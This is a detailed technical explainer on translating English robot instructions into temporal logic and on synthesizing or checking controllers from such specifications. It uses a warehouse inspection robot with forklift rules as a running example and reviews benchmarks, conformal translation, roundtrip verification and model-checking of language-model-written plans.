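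English and colleagues tested GinSign on VLTL-Bench, their own benchmark, which covers search and rescue, traffic lights and a warehouse. They scored each translator before linking, when only the structure has to be right, and again afterwards. Lang2LTL, an older system, got the structure right every time, but after linking, its formulas were equivalent to the reference in only 73.6% of cases for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for the warehouse. GinSign also got the structure right every time, and after linking it scored 98.3%, 93.4% and 95.0% respectively, or about 95.5% overall.

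The inspection robot's order could be mistranslated in the same way. Many people call a loading bay a loading dock. If the software links "return to the dock" to the loading bay, the task becomes F(pump ∧ F bay). The pump is in the bay, so the robot completes this task as soon as it starts the inspection, without ever returning to its own dock. The formula's structure is correct, and only someone who knows the building's place names would notice the mistake.

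GinSign's result comes from one benchmark with small signatures. The method also assumes the signature stays the same during use, and it doesn't yet link numbers or time limits, which real instructions often contain.

### Grammar-constrained output

A language model writes a formula one token (a symbol or piece of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. This procedure can leave a bracket open or put two operators where only one is allowed. *Grammar-constrained output* prevents such errors. A small program tracks the formula so far and determines which tokens the grammar of LTL allows next. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose them. After "F(", for example, a proposition, a "¬" or another opening bracket may follow, but "∧" or a closing bracket may not.

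GraFT restricts the model's choice of next token from about 32,000 options to between one and 20. It applies the same restriction during training, so the model does not have to learn to avoid impossible tokens. Every formula that GraFT finishes is well formed.

But F(pump ∧ F dock), F pump ∧ F dock and G ¬pump are all well formed, and only one of them is the inspection order. Sundarsingh and colleagues found that misplaced brackets caused most of the errors in their own experiments. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model wrote

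F(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3

when it should have written

F(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3)

The first version requires the robot to be at the monument from step 0 onwards, so a robot that starts anywhere else violates it before moving.

GraFT's accuracy also depends heavily on the test. With 2,000 training examples from the same datasets, it translated more than 99% of instructions correctly on each of three standard benchmarks. These benchmarks contain many sentences but few formulas. One has 2,130 sentences and only 39 different lifted formulas. When English and colleagues trained GraFT on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, accuracy was 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which dataset they left out. Unfamiliar sentences explain only part of the drop, because GraFT also did much worse in this experiment on the datasets it had trained on.

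### Three benchmarks and the scores in November 2026

The recent paper *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, by Schön, Banse and colleagues at ETH Zürich, describes a translator designed to run on the robot itself, without a network connection. The translator answers a fixed set of questions about the instruction instead of generating text. For example, it determines whether the instruction bans a place and, if so, which one. An ordinary program then assembles the formula from the answers. The questions follow the pattern catalogue described in the previous section.

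For formulas that no catalogue covers, another version of the translator builds the formula from the outside in. Suppose that whenever the robot is at street 5, it has to stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4:

G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

The model chooses G in its first pass and → in its second. The third pass fills the two open places with street_5 and U, the fourth adds ¬ and house_4, and the fifth adds parking_lot_2. Each operator opens one new place for each argument it takes, so the result is again always well formed.

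The team used three benchmarks:

- *Open APs* consists of 678 instructions, which Sundarsingh and colleagues wrote, for a robot that visits numbered places, carries objects and takes photos. ("AP" is short for atomic proposition.) The translator doesn't know the names of the places in advance.
- *Unseen Patterns* consists of 1,992 sentences about five colours, with eight wordings for each of 249 formulas. No test formula has the same arrangement of operators as any formula in the training data.
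- *Mine Rover* consists of 599 commands for a wheeled rover in an underground mine. A language model reworded them to resemble what a human operator would type. The rover has a fixed list of 36 propositions.

The scores give the percentage of formulas that were equivalent to the reference:

| Translator | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (cloud) | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
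| GPT-6 Astra (cloud) | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Question-answering translator (local) | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best fine-tuned local language model | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best of 20 local language models without fine-tuning | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

The cloud models received rules and examples in their prompts but no special training. Each ran only once, and GPT-6 Astra ran at a low reasoning setting, so the small differences between the two are weak evidence that either model is better, and neither figure is an upper limit.

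The local translator came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the mine commands, where the questions are designed to cover every formula. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, it took 1.31 seconds per mine command, compared with 6.37 for the fine-tuned Qwen model. On Unseen Patterns, where the local translator has to make several passes, it was slower than the Qwen model, at 7.47 seconds compared with 1.90.

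Schön and colleagues also split accuracy into the share of intended formulas that the translator can express and its accuracy on those formulas. On Open APs, the catalogue covers 99.4% of the reference formulas, so gaps in the catalogue account for less than one of the 20 missing percentage points, and adding patterns would hardly help. The rest come mainly from wrong answers to the questions, with some from typos and inconsistent names in the data.

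The study also found that the fine-tuned language models did not always write the same formula on the Raspberry Pi as on a laptop. The formulas matched for 84.2% to 98.8% of the instructions, depending on the model and benchmark. The two processors add the same numbers in a different order. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and so alter the rest of the formula. Average accuracy barely changed, but an engineer who had approved a formula on the laptop could not assume that the robot would produce the same one. The question-answering translator gave identical formulas on both machines.

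### Why unfamiliar nesting is hardest

Every translator in the table did worst on Unseen Patterns, except the models without fine-tuning. A translator that has seen many orders of the form "visit A, then B" can reuse the formula's shape and change the names. When an order has a new shape, it has to work out how to nest the operators. The number of possible shapes grows quickly with each level of nesting, so no training set can contain them all. English also doesn't mark nesting with brackets, so a reader has to infer how much of the sentence a word like "until" or "whenever" applies to.

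The Zürich experiment supports this explanation. The team first trained their translator only on the benchmark's own 4,680 training sentences. It got 44.1% of the test formulas right, and in the run whose errors they analysed, 96% of the wrong formulas had their operators in the wrong arrangement. The team then added generated sentences with many other arrangements, still excluding the arrangements used in the test, and the score rose to 66.3%.

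Errors also build up within a formula. The street example has seven symbols, so a translator that chose each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole formula right only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). In practice, the errors aren't independent, because a wrong operator near the top changes what belongs below it.

The cloud models were not trained on this benchmark, so its split between familiar and unfamiliar shapes does not apply to them in the same way. They still got about a quarter of these formulas wrong, which suggests that nesting is difficult in itself.

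### From one instruction to twenty

A warehouse has more than one rule. If a translator gets each instruction right with probability 0.972, the highest score in the table, and its errors are independent, the chance that twenty instructions are all correct is

0.972²⁰ ≈ 0.57

The chance of translating all twenty instructions correctly falls to 15% when the translator is right on 91.0% of instructions, and to about one in 400 when it is right on 74.0%. To be 95% sure that all twenty are correct, a manager would need a translator that is right 99.74% of the time.

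Real errors are probably not independent. A translator that wrongly links "dock" to the loading bay may do so in every rule that mentions the dock. The chance of a perfect set is then higher than 57%, but a set with errors tends to contain several. The expected number of wrong formulas is still 0.56 in twenty, and the score doesn't show which ones are wrong.

### Conformal translation: asking when unsure

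Sundarsingh and colleagues try to identify the doubtful cases with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that has a known chance of including the correct one. Their system builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time, asking a language model ten times at each step what comes next. If seven replies are F and three are G, F has a frequency of 0.7 and G has a frequency of 0.3. The system keeps every answer whose frequency reaches a threshold.

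The threshold comes from a *calibration set*, which in the team's experiments contained 200 instructions with known formulas. For each instruction, the team recorded the lowest frequency that the correct answer received at any step. For a target of 95%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these 200 values. If a new instruction comes from the same source as the calibration set, its lowest frequency is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 positions in the ranking, and in 191 of them it meets the threshold. The sets of kept answers therefore include the correct one at every step with a probability of at least 191/201, which is just over 95%.

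If only one answer remains, the system uses it without user input. If several remain, it sends the same question to a second language model and keeps only the answers that appear in both models' sets. If more than one still remains, the user chooses. If the correct answer is missing, the user can stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that, over many instructions, at least the target share will be translated into correct formulas. The proof assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and that users pick the correct answer whenever the system offers it, which may be harder than it sounds. Because this guarantee is an average, it doesn't mean the forklift rule has a 95% chance of being right, and unusual instructions may be mistranslated much more often than common ones.

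With GPT-4o as the main model, the system came close to its targets:

| Target | Correct, familiar instructions | Asked the user | Correct, unfamiliar instructions | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

The "asked" columns count instructions for which the system had to ask the user at least once. Without the second model, it had to ask the user on 36.5% of the familiar instructions at the 99% target. When it took the most frequent answer at each step and never asked, it translated 87.4% of a similar sample correctly.

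The familiar instructions came from the same pool of 1,000 as the calibration set, which is the most favourable case. The unfamiliar ones involved new activities, such as relaying messages and greeting people. At the 99% target, the failure rate rose from under 1% on familiar instructions to 15.5% on unfamiliar ones, but the share of instructions that led to a question rose only from 4% to 6%. So when the system receives a kind of instruction it was not calibrated for, the lack of a question is weak evidence that the formula is right.

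A change of speaker can have the same effect as a change of topic. Suppose the day manager writes the calibration formulas and always means the entry ban, while the night manager uses the same words for the presence ban. The system may meet its target on the day manager's instructions and still mistranslate the night manager's rule every time. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the interpretations in the calibration data.

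In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), the system translates the finished formula back into English, and a judge scores how well the result matches the original instruction in logic, order in time and time limits. The system returns the formula only if the combined score meets a calibrated threshold. In one example, it withheld a formula that scored 95 for logic but only 40 for time limits. It also withheld one in which misplaced brackets made "until" apply to only part of what it should. Results for a method that can withhold formulas need to include both the accuracy of those it returns and the share it withholds, because it could achieve high accuracy by returning only the easy ones.

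### Roundtrip checking, and errors that survive it

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) makes the final comparison with a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, rather than with a score from a model acting as judge. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a new formula, each in a separate call with no memory of the others. The solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, so nobody has to write a reference formula.

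The team tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They used first-order logic rather than LTL, so the results do not carry over directly to robot instructions. Across both models, the two formulas initially agreed for 57% of the rules. When they disagreed, a model judged which of the three translations had gone wrong, then redid it and the steps after it. After up to three repairs, agreement rose to 83%.

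Passing the check is useful evidence that a formula is faithful to the original rule. One member of the team, who did not know the solver's verdicts, compared 25 formulas with the original rules. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were also faithful. In those eight cases, the error had probably occurred during the translation back, so a failed check is a reason to review the original formula but doesn't show that it is wrong. These figures are only a rough indication because they come from 25 rules and a single judge.

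A passed check can also be misleading. Suppose the manager means the entry ban, but the model translates the order as G(forklift → ¬bay). An accurate translation back into English would be "The robot must never be in the bay while a forklift is there." Any competent translator would turn this sentence back into the same formula. The solver would correctly report that the two formulas are equivalent, but both would be wrong, because the second was translated from a description of the first and not from the manager's own words. The same thing happens if the first translation drops a condition, because the English version and the second formula leave it out too.

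Amrollahi and colleagues give the dropped condition as an example of what the check cannot detect. They partly compensate with a separate language model that compares the original rule with the English version. That model flagged about 15% of the rules that had passed, although it is unreliable on legal text. They also advise against using the formulas in autonomous systems unless an independent expert in formal methods has reviewed them, even if the formulas pass every check.

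## Building a controller from a formal specification

Once an expert has approved the formulas for the forklift order, engineers need a controller that makes the robot obey them. They could program one by hand and verify it afterwards, or use *synthesis*, in which an algorithm computes the controller. The algorithm takes the specification and a model of the robot and its surroundings, and either produces a controller that satisfies the specification or reports that it found none. Engineers call such a controller *correct by construction*, because the proof that the algorithm is right covers every controller it produces. The proof doesn't cover the formulas and model that people supply.

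### A game against the forklift

The algorithm treats the problem as a game between two players. The *system* is the robot, which controls *bay*, *pump* and *dock*. The *environment* is everything the robot does not control, here only *forklift*. At each step the environment moves first, then the robot senses the result and moves. A specification is *realizable* if the robot has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does, and the controller is that strategy written as an automaton. A controller that can handle the worst possible forklift driver can also handle ordinary drivers, who are not trying to defeat the robot.

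The algorithm finds a strategy by working backwards. It discards every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the robot without a permitted reply. Removing these states may leave the robot without a safe reply in others, so the algorithm repeats the step until there are no more states to discard. Among the remaining states, it finds those from which the robot can reach the goal in one step whatever the environment does, then in two, and so on.

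The calculation also exposes contradictions that people overlook. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) wrote ten rules for a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. The original rules required the robot to start herding any cat it sensed unless it was already herding a mouse, to herd any dog it sensed unless it was already herding a cat, and never to herd a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appeared at the same moment, the robot could not follow all the rules. The algorithm produced no controller until the team added an exception for dogs.

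### What synthesis costs

For full LTL, the usual method turns the formula into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. It then makes the automaton deterministic, so that each input leads to exactly one next state, and this step can cause a second exponential increase. In the worst case, the final automaton is therefore doubly exponential in the size of the formula. For scale, 2^(2^n) is about 65,000 for n = 4 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), this discouraged many engineers from ever trying synthesis on a system of any size.

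Their way round it is to restrict specifications to a form called *General Reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1):

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

GF *p* means that *p* holds infinitely often. Each *p* is an assumption about the environment and each *q* is a guarantee by the system. For robots, Kress-Gazit and colleagues add starting conditions and rules for single steps to both sides:

(start<sub>e</sub> ∧ G step<sub>e</sub> ∧ GF goal<sub>e</sub>) → (start<sub>s</sub> ∧ G step<sub>s</sub> ∧ GF goal<sub>s</sub>)

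where *e* stands for the environment and *s* for the system. The forklift bans are step rules for the system. The task F(pump ∧ F dock) does not fit as it stands, because GR(1) goals have to recur. The standard remedy is a proposition that acts as a memory. *Seen* starts false, becomes true when the robot inspects the pump and then stays true:

G(X seen ↔ (seen ∨ X pump))

A second memory, *done*, becomes true once the robot is at the dock with *seen* true. The goal is then GF done.

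The worst-case running time for GR(1) specifications grows with the cube of the number of states. Each state is one combination of true and false values for all the propositions, so adding a proposition can double the number of states. Seven propositions give at most 128 states, and thirty can give more than a billion. GR(1) therefore removes only one of the two exponentials, and the running time can still grow exponentially with the number of propositions. GR(1) also excludes some specifications, such as FG *p*, which requires *p* to hold forever from some unspecified point on.

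### Which forklift rules a robot can obey

Suppose the robot needs one step to cross the threshold of the bay in either direction, and one more to get from the threshold to the pump. A new proposition, *commit*, is true when the robot's current command will put it in the bay, or keep it there, at the next step:

G(commit ↔ X bay)

The proposition is needed because the robot senses before it moves. If its position could change in the same step as the sensor reading, the model would show the robot already outside the bay the instant a forklift appeared.

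The table covers the entry ban, the presence ban and the exit rule, which gives the robot one step to get out. In every case the robot also has to complete its task.

| Rule | Assumption about forklifts | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ban: G((forklift ∧ ¬bay) → X ¬bay) | None | No |
| Entry ban | The bay is free of them infinitely often | Yes |
| Presence ban: G(forklift → ¬bay) | The bay is free of them infinitely often | No |
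| Presence ban | The same, plus an interlock | Yes |
| Exit rule: G(forklift → X ¬bay) | The bay is free of them infinitely often | No |
| Exit rule | The bay is free of them for two steps running, infinitely often | Yes |

Without an assumption about forklifts, one can park in the bay forever, and the entry ban then keeps the robot outside. If the engineers assume that the bay is free of forklifts infinitely often (GF ¬forklift), the robot can wait at the threshold until it senses an empty bay and then drive in. A forklift may arrive in the same step as the robot or later, but the entry ban allows the robot to carry on in either case.

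A robot that is inside or has committed to entering cannot get out of an arriving forklift's way in time, because leaving takes a step. The robot can therefore be certain of obeying the presence ban only if it never enters, which means it never inspects the pump.

A robot can always obey the exit rule by leaving whenever it senses a forklift. But if a forklift returns at every other step, the robot has to turn round after crossing the threshold and never reaches the pump. It needs the bay to stay empty for two steps in a row. Assuming this will happen is a stronger assumption than "the bay is sometimes empty", and someone who knows the delivery schedule would have to confirm it.

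### The interlock, and what the guarantee then depends on

Suppose the warehouse installs an interlock, a gate that shuts forklifts out while the robot is in the bay or about to enter. The engineers can add it as an assumption:

G((¬forklift ∧ (bay ∨ commit)) → X ¬forklift)

If the bay is free of forklifts and the robot is in it or has committed to entering, no forklift will be in the bay at the next step. This makes the presence ban realizable, because the robot can wait until the bay is empty, commit to entering, and have the bay to itself until it leaves.

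*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) lists what each kind of GR(1) clause may mention. An assumption about a single step cannot refer to the robot's next move, because the environment moves first. So the engineers cannot write G(X bay → X ¬forklift) and must use *commit* in place of X bay.

Leaving out "¬forklift" on the left would be a more dangerous mistake. In the model, a parked forklift would then disappear as soon as the robot committed to entering, so a controller that drives into an occupied bay would count as correct. One sign of this mistake is that the presence ban would become realizable even if forklifts could otherwise park for ever.

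The effect of a failed assumption depends on its type. If a forklift parks in the bay for good, the robot never finishes but still obeys the ban. Slugs, the synthesis program that Conner and colleagues use, requires the system to follow its step rules for as long as the environment has followed its own. If the gate sticks open and a forklift drives in beside the robot, the environment has broken a step rule and the guarantee is void. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that the automaton then most likely has no valid transition left, so execution halts. In this example, the robot would stay in the bay with the forklift.

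Assumptions can also be stricter than they need to be. In a doctoral thesis, Nayak (2026) observes that this is common and leads to conservative designs. For instance, the gate keeps forklifts out of the whole bay even when the robot is in a far corner.

An assumption that is true at first can also let the robot avoid its goals, if the robot can make it false. Suppose the engineers add the assumption that forklifts keep coming, written GF forklift. The robot can now drive into the empty bay and stay there. The interlock then keeps every forklift out, which makes the assumption false, and a GR(1) formula with a false recurring assumption no longer requires the system to reach its goals. The robot therefore satisfies the specification without ever returning to its dock.

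Conner and colleagues check for this kind of loophole before synthesis, then search the finished controller for states from which the goal is out of reach. They ran six comparisons using models of a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a mobile robot that moves objects, and a quadcopter. In these, they varied how the specification handled actions that fail and must be retried. Only one formulation gave executable controllers in all six. Another could produce controllers that got stuck in loops and could never reach the goal, even though the specification was realizable. The team's software rejects any controller that fails the second check.

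### Explaining in English why an order is impossible

When synthesis fails, a bare error message is of little use to someone who gave the order in English. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that synthesizes controllers from English commands and explains failures in English. The system, which predates large language models, uses a parser to pick out each verb and its arguments, and the VerbNet database groups verbs such as "carry", "lug" and "haul". Fixed templates then produce GR(1) formulas, using memory propositions like *seen* for orders such as "Go to the hallway". The software records each translation as a tree with the English sentence at the root and the formulas at the leaves, so it can trace any formula back to the words that produced it.

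Fourteen inexperienced users directed a simulated robot that searched a building and defused bombs, and all of them completed the mission. The team counted 526 of the 559 commands it analysed (94.1%) as understood, and the system built and ran a controller for each. The team based this count on the system's own responses and did not compare formulas with a reference, so the figure is not comparable with the translation scores in the previous section. When the system failed, it usually gave the user useful feedback. For example, when one user typed "If there is a bomb, defuse it", the system replied that it did not understand what "it" meant.

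Lignos and colleagues distinguish *unsatisfiable* orders, which the robot cannot carry out whatever happens around it, from *unrealizable* ones, which some behaviour of the environment can stop it from carrying out. In both cases, the software looks for a *minimal core*, a set of rules that are impossible together but become possible if any one is removed. One way to find it is to remove each rule in turn and run synthesis again. If a controller now exists, the rule belongs to the core and is put back. Otherwise, it stays out.

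A core can contain rules that look irrelevant. In one example, a hospital robot had these orders: "Don't activate your camera in any restricted area", "Avoid the lounge", "Start in hall c" and "Always activate your camera". Hall c is a restricted area, so the two camera orders clearly conflict there. The software also listed the lounge rule because the lounge is unrestricted and next to the hall. Without that rule, the robot could have obeyed the other three by moving straight into the lounge as it turned the camera on.

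When orders are unrealizable, the user can play the robot in a game against the software. Given "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the software moves the person being followed into the kitchen, blocks the user's attempt to follow and displays the rule that forbids it. The user can then drop the kitchen rule or add the assumption that the person never goes there.

A shorter kind of explanation is a list of environment moves that defeats every controller. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) compute such lists for shields, which engineers also build by synthesis. In one example, the environment sets a whole number *x* and the system sets a whole number *y*. If *x* is below 2, *y* has to be above 1 at the next step, and if *x* is 2 or more, *y* has to be below *x*. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the system has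 no valid move at the second step, because *y* would have to be a whole number above 1 and below 2.

*Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes a robot that works out which moves by the environment would defeat it and asks the user about them without being prompted. If the user answers yes, the robot adds the corresponding formula and tries synthesis again. For the presence ban, it might ask whether forklifts stay out of the bay while the robot is inside. A user who says yes gets a controller, but the answer does not itself keep forklifts out.

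### From continuous motion to finite states

The game has a finite number of states, but a robot's position and heading vary continuously, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues divide the floor into cells. Small controllers provably drive the robot from any point in a cell to a chosen neighbouring cell, and the synthesized automaton only has to choose which neighbour. They model the robot as a point that can move in any direction.

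A car or a bicycle cannot move sideways, so its state must include its heading as well as its position. *Abstraction-based control* lays one grid over the vehicle's possible states and another over its possible commands. For every state cell and command, software computes all the cells where the vehicle could end up from any starting point in that cell. The algorithm then solves the game on this grid. While the vehicle is running, the controller looks up the current cell and applies a command that the strategy allows there.

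The guarantee carries over to the vehicle because the grid includes every movement that the modelled vehicle can make. It also includes some that the vehicle would never make, so if the algorithm finds no controller, a finer grid may still yield one. But finer grids take more computation. A floor of 8 by 5 metres, with cells 10 cm wide and headings 0.1 radians apart, requires about 250,000 cells. Halving the spacing of both positions and headings multiplies that number by eight, and adding another quantity, such as speed, multiplies it again.

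*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) adds an English interface to this method. The user describes a floor with obstacles, a starting point and one or more targets. GPT-4o turns the description into a few lines of code with the coordinates, and a synthesis program called Dionysos computes a controller for a bicycle-like vehicle. A second GPT-4o agent compares the code with the description and sends back corrections at most twice. The team kept the limit low because in longer exchanges the first agent sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass.

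The test set had 20 problems, each in three wordings:

| Method | Correct instructions (of 60) | Problems solved in at least one wording (of 20) | Problems solved in all three wordings (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o plans the route itself | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o writes the code, Dionysos builds the controller | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| The same, with the checking agent | 39 | 16 | 10 |

Synthesis made a large difference, but even the full system handled every wording of only half of the problems. The checking agent stopped most, but not all, of the wrong code from running. Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the method as a whole has no formal guarantee. If GPT-4o puts an obstacle in the wrong place, Dionysos computes a controller that provably avoids that place, but not necessarily the real obstacle. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably score higher, but the guarantee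 would still cover only the step from the formal specification to the controller.

In *T³ Planner*, Li and Zhao (2025) tested an older system in which a language model translates an instruction into STL and a solver computes the route. They too found that most failures came from the translation. Their own system, in which language models propose routes and software checks them against an STL formula, had a success rate 30 to 40% higher. The comparison is not quite even, because people had verified the formulas their own system used, while the older system had to produce its own.

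### Is the model too simple for real ground?

Many roboticists object that synthesis works only on models that leave out the difficulties of real terrain. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume a fully known map and sensors that are never wrong, and say that finite models are harder to obtain for vehicles with complicated dynamics. A robot on a wet ramp may slide, and a grid of a legged robot's possible states would need dozens of dimensions. Tumova and colleagues agree that discrete models omit finer details of a robot's dynamics.

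They address this by using this kind of synthesis for long-term planning and high-level decisions, and other methods to produce the motion. The warehouse robot's synthesized controller would decide when to enter the bay, and a conventional one would steer. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) divides the work similarly, applying synthesis to the high-level commands that a language model gives a four-legged robot.

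The division works only if the robot's motion matches the high-level model. The analysis of the exit rule assumed that the robot can leave the bay in one step. If its wheels slip and it takes three steps, the robot breaks the rule even though its controller made every decision correctly. Conner and colleagues avoid fixed durations. Their controller starts an action and waits for the software underneath to report success or failure before choosing the next one. They have flown a quadcopter this way. In the warehouse, the gate would stay shut until the robot reported that it was out, however long that took. The presence ban would then depend on that report being true rather than on how fast the robot can leave.

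## Checking plans and programs written by language models before they run

Synthesis needs a specification that covers the whole task. The rule "never turn while a pedestrian is in view" doesn't specify how to turn right at a stop sign, so a controller synthesized from it could stay parked. Alternatively, a language model can propose the behaviour, since it has learned from many descriptions of how people drive, and a verifier can check the proposal against the rule. Checking also has a lower worst-case running time, which is singly exponential in the length of the formula rather than doubly exponential as in full LTL synthesis.

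*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model paired with a validator program against Fast Downward, a classical planner. The language model proposes and repairs plans, and the validator accepts a plan only if every action's preconditions hold and the last action reaches the goal. Fast Downward did as well or better when the goal used the same terms as the descriptions of the actions. When the terms differed, for example because the goal was "heated" and the action was "toast", EvoPlan solved 98 to 100% of the tasks on two benchmarks, while Fast Downward solved 44% on one and none on the other. EvoPlan's language model handles these differences by rewriting the goal before the validator receives it, so the validator cannot detect a wrong rewriting.

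### GLM2FSA: from written steps to a checked automaton

*Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2025) describes GLM2FSA, an algorithm that turns a language model's written advice into an automaton. The paper's main example is the task "Turn right at the stop sign".

They ask GPT-4 for the steps, then for the substeps of each step. The answers come in free English, so another query asks GPT-4 to rephrase them using only the five observations and six actions that the driving system defines. The result is roughly this:

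- 1.1 Approach the intersection.
- 1.2 Stop.
- 2.1 Observe traffic.
- 2.2 Wait if there is a pedestrian.
- 2.3 Wait if there is a car. Otherwise, go to 3.1.
- 3.1 Turn right.
- 3.2 Go straight.

A program then uses fixed keyword rules to build the automaton. Each step becomes a state. A plain instruction such as "stop" becomes a transition that outputs this action and leads to the next state. "If" adds a condition to the transition, and "wait" adds a loop that keeps the automaton in the same state until the condition changes.

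The system's designer supplies a model of the surroundings, which defines the observations that can follow one another, and five driving rules in LTL. One of them is that the car must not move off or turn while it observes a pedestrian:

G(pedestrian → ¬(turn_left ∨ turn_right ∨ go_straight))

The published formula has "and" where the arrow should be, presumably a misprint. As written, it would require a pedestrian to be in view at every step, which no controller can ensure.

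The model checker NuSMV combines the controller with the model of the surroundings and searches every behavior the combined system allows. It found a counterexample in which the car turns right with a pedestrian present. The controller checks for pedestrians at 2.2 and for cars at 2.3 but never rechecks for pedestrians, so somebody can step into the road while the car waits for a gap in the traffic. Yang and colleagues remark that a human could easily have missed this too. An inspection robot's plan would have the same flaw if it told the robot to wait for a forklift to leave the bay, then wait for another robot to leave the pump, then drive in without checking the bay again.

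A person reads the counterexample and changes the prompt. In this case, the new prompt asked for steps that turn right only when the way is clear of both pedestrians and cars. In the revised steps, the car returns to step 2.1 if it observes either one. The new automaton satisfied all the rules, and the team ran it on a real robot.

Yang and colleagues generated 200 controllers, 25 for each of eight driving tasks. Refinement raised the probability of satisfying the rules by 40 percent, to over 90 percent within two rounds. A person wrote the revisions, so these figures depend on that person's skill as well as on GPT-4. The controllers that still fail are less worrying than the figure suggests, because the model checker identifies them and nobody has to run them. The controllers that pass satisfy five rules in one model, and the team extends the result to the robot only if its perception is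 accurate.

Newer systems leave the revision to the language model. EvoPlan returns to the model the action that failed and the precondition it did not meet. *SafeInferCom* (2026) checks candidate plans while the model is still reasoning, because further reasoning can overwrite a valid plan. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of model-written programs for physical machines, describes a method that converts generated robot programs into automata to check them against rules. The method comes with a proof that, under stated assumptions, programs that pass individually also satisfy the rules when combined. Its developers further trained GPT-4o-mini on the programs that passed, which raised its probability of writing compliant programs for unfamiliar kinds of task by an average of 30 percent.

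### CEDAR: learning the automaton from yes-or-no answers

In *CEDAR*, Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026) use the language model to judge whether sample traces fit an instruction, rather than to write steps or code for the behaviour. A learning algorithm builds an automaton from the model's answers. They tested this in the video game Minecraft, where one instruction was to craft a diamond pickaxe and keep collecting diamonds, but sleep at night.

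The game's interface provides 1,429 actions, objects and events, and a language model first selects the few that the instruction needs. The learner then composes traces from these symbols and asks GPT-5.5 about each one.

The learner uses these questions to find out which histories can lead to the same state of the automaton. Under the forklift entry ban, the same continuations are acceptable whether nothing has happened yet or a forklift has come and gone, so these two histories can share a state. If a forklift is in the bay and the robot is outside, entering at the next step is unacceptable, so this history needs a different state. With enough correct answers, the learner would produce the automaton from the first section, with the states "free", "barred" and "violated". GPT-5.5 sometimes answers wrongly, so the learner compares two histories over many continuations and separates them only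 if the answers differ more often than the expected error rate would explain.

The language model's answers also influence how the learner interprets the rule. In run C from the section on translation, a forklift drives into the bay while the robot is already there. If the language model accepts this trace, the learner moves towards the entry ban; if the model rejects it, the learner moves towards the presence ban.

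CEDAR learns one automaton for the skill of mining diamonds and another for the constraint of sleeping at night. It tests the skill by running it in the game and returns any mismatch to the learner as a counterexample. For constraints, a person can supply the counterexamples. CEDAR then *intersects* the two automata, building a third that tracks the current state of both and accepts a trace only if both would. The skill has seven states and the sleep rule nine, so there are 63 possible pairs, of which 17 can occur. The sleep rule stays in force for the whole mining trip because it is part of every state of the combined controller.

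The team compared CEDAR with Voyager and CodeAct, two agents in which a language model writes code. Both could read the same information about the game. The team ran each of them with and without an added assertion that the agent has to sleep at night, five times per condition:

| Method | Found a diamond | Obeyed the sleep rule | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
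| Voyager with assertion | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CodeAct | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CodeAct with assertion | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CEDAR | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The assertion takes effect only when a piece of code finishes, so a long mining routine that starts in the afternoon can continue into the night.

The row for Voyager with the assertion contains an error. If four of five runs found a diamond and two of the five obeyed the rule, at least one must have done both, so either the joint figure should be 1 or 2 of 5, or one of the other two figures is wrong. CEDAR would still perform better.

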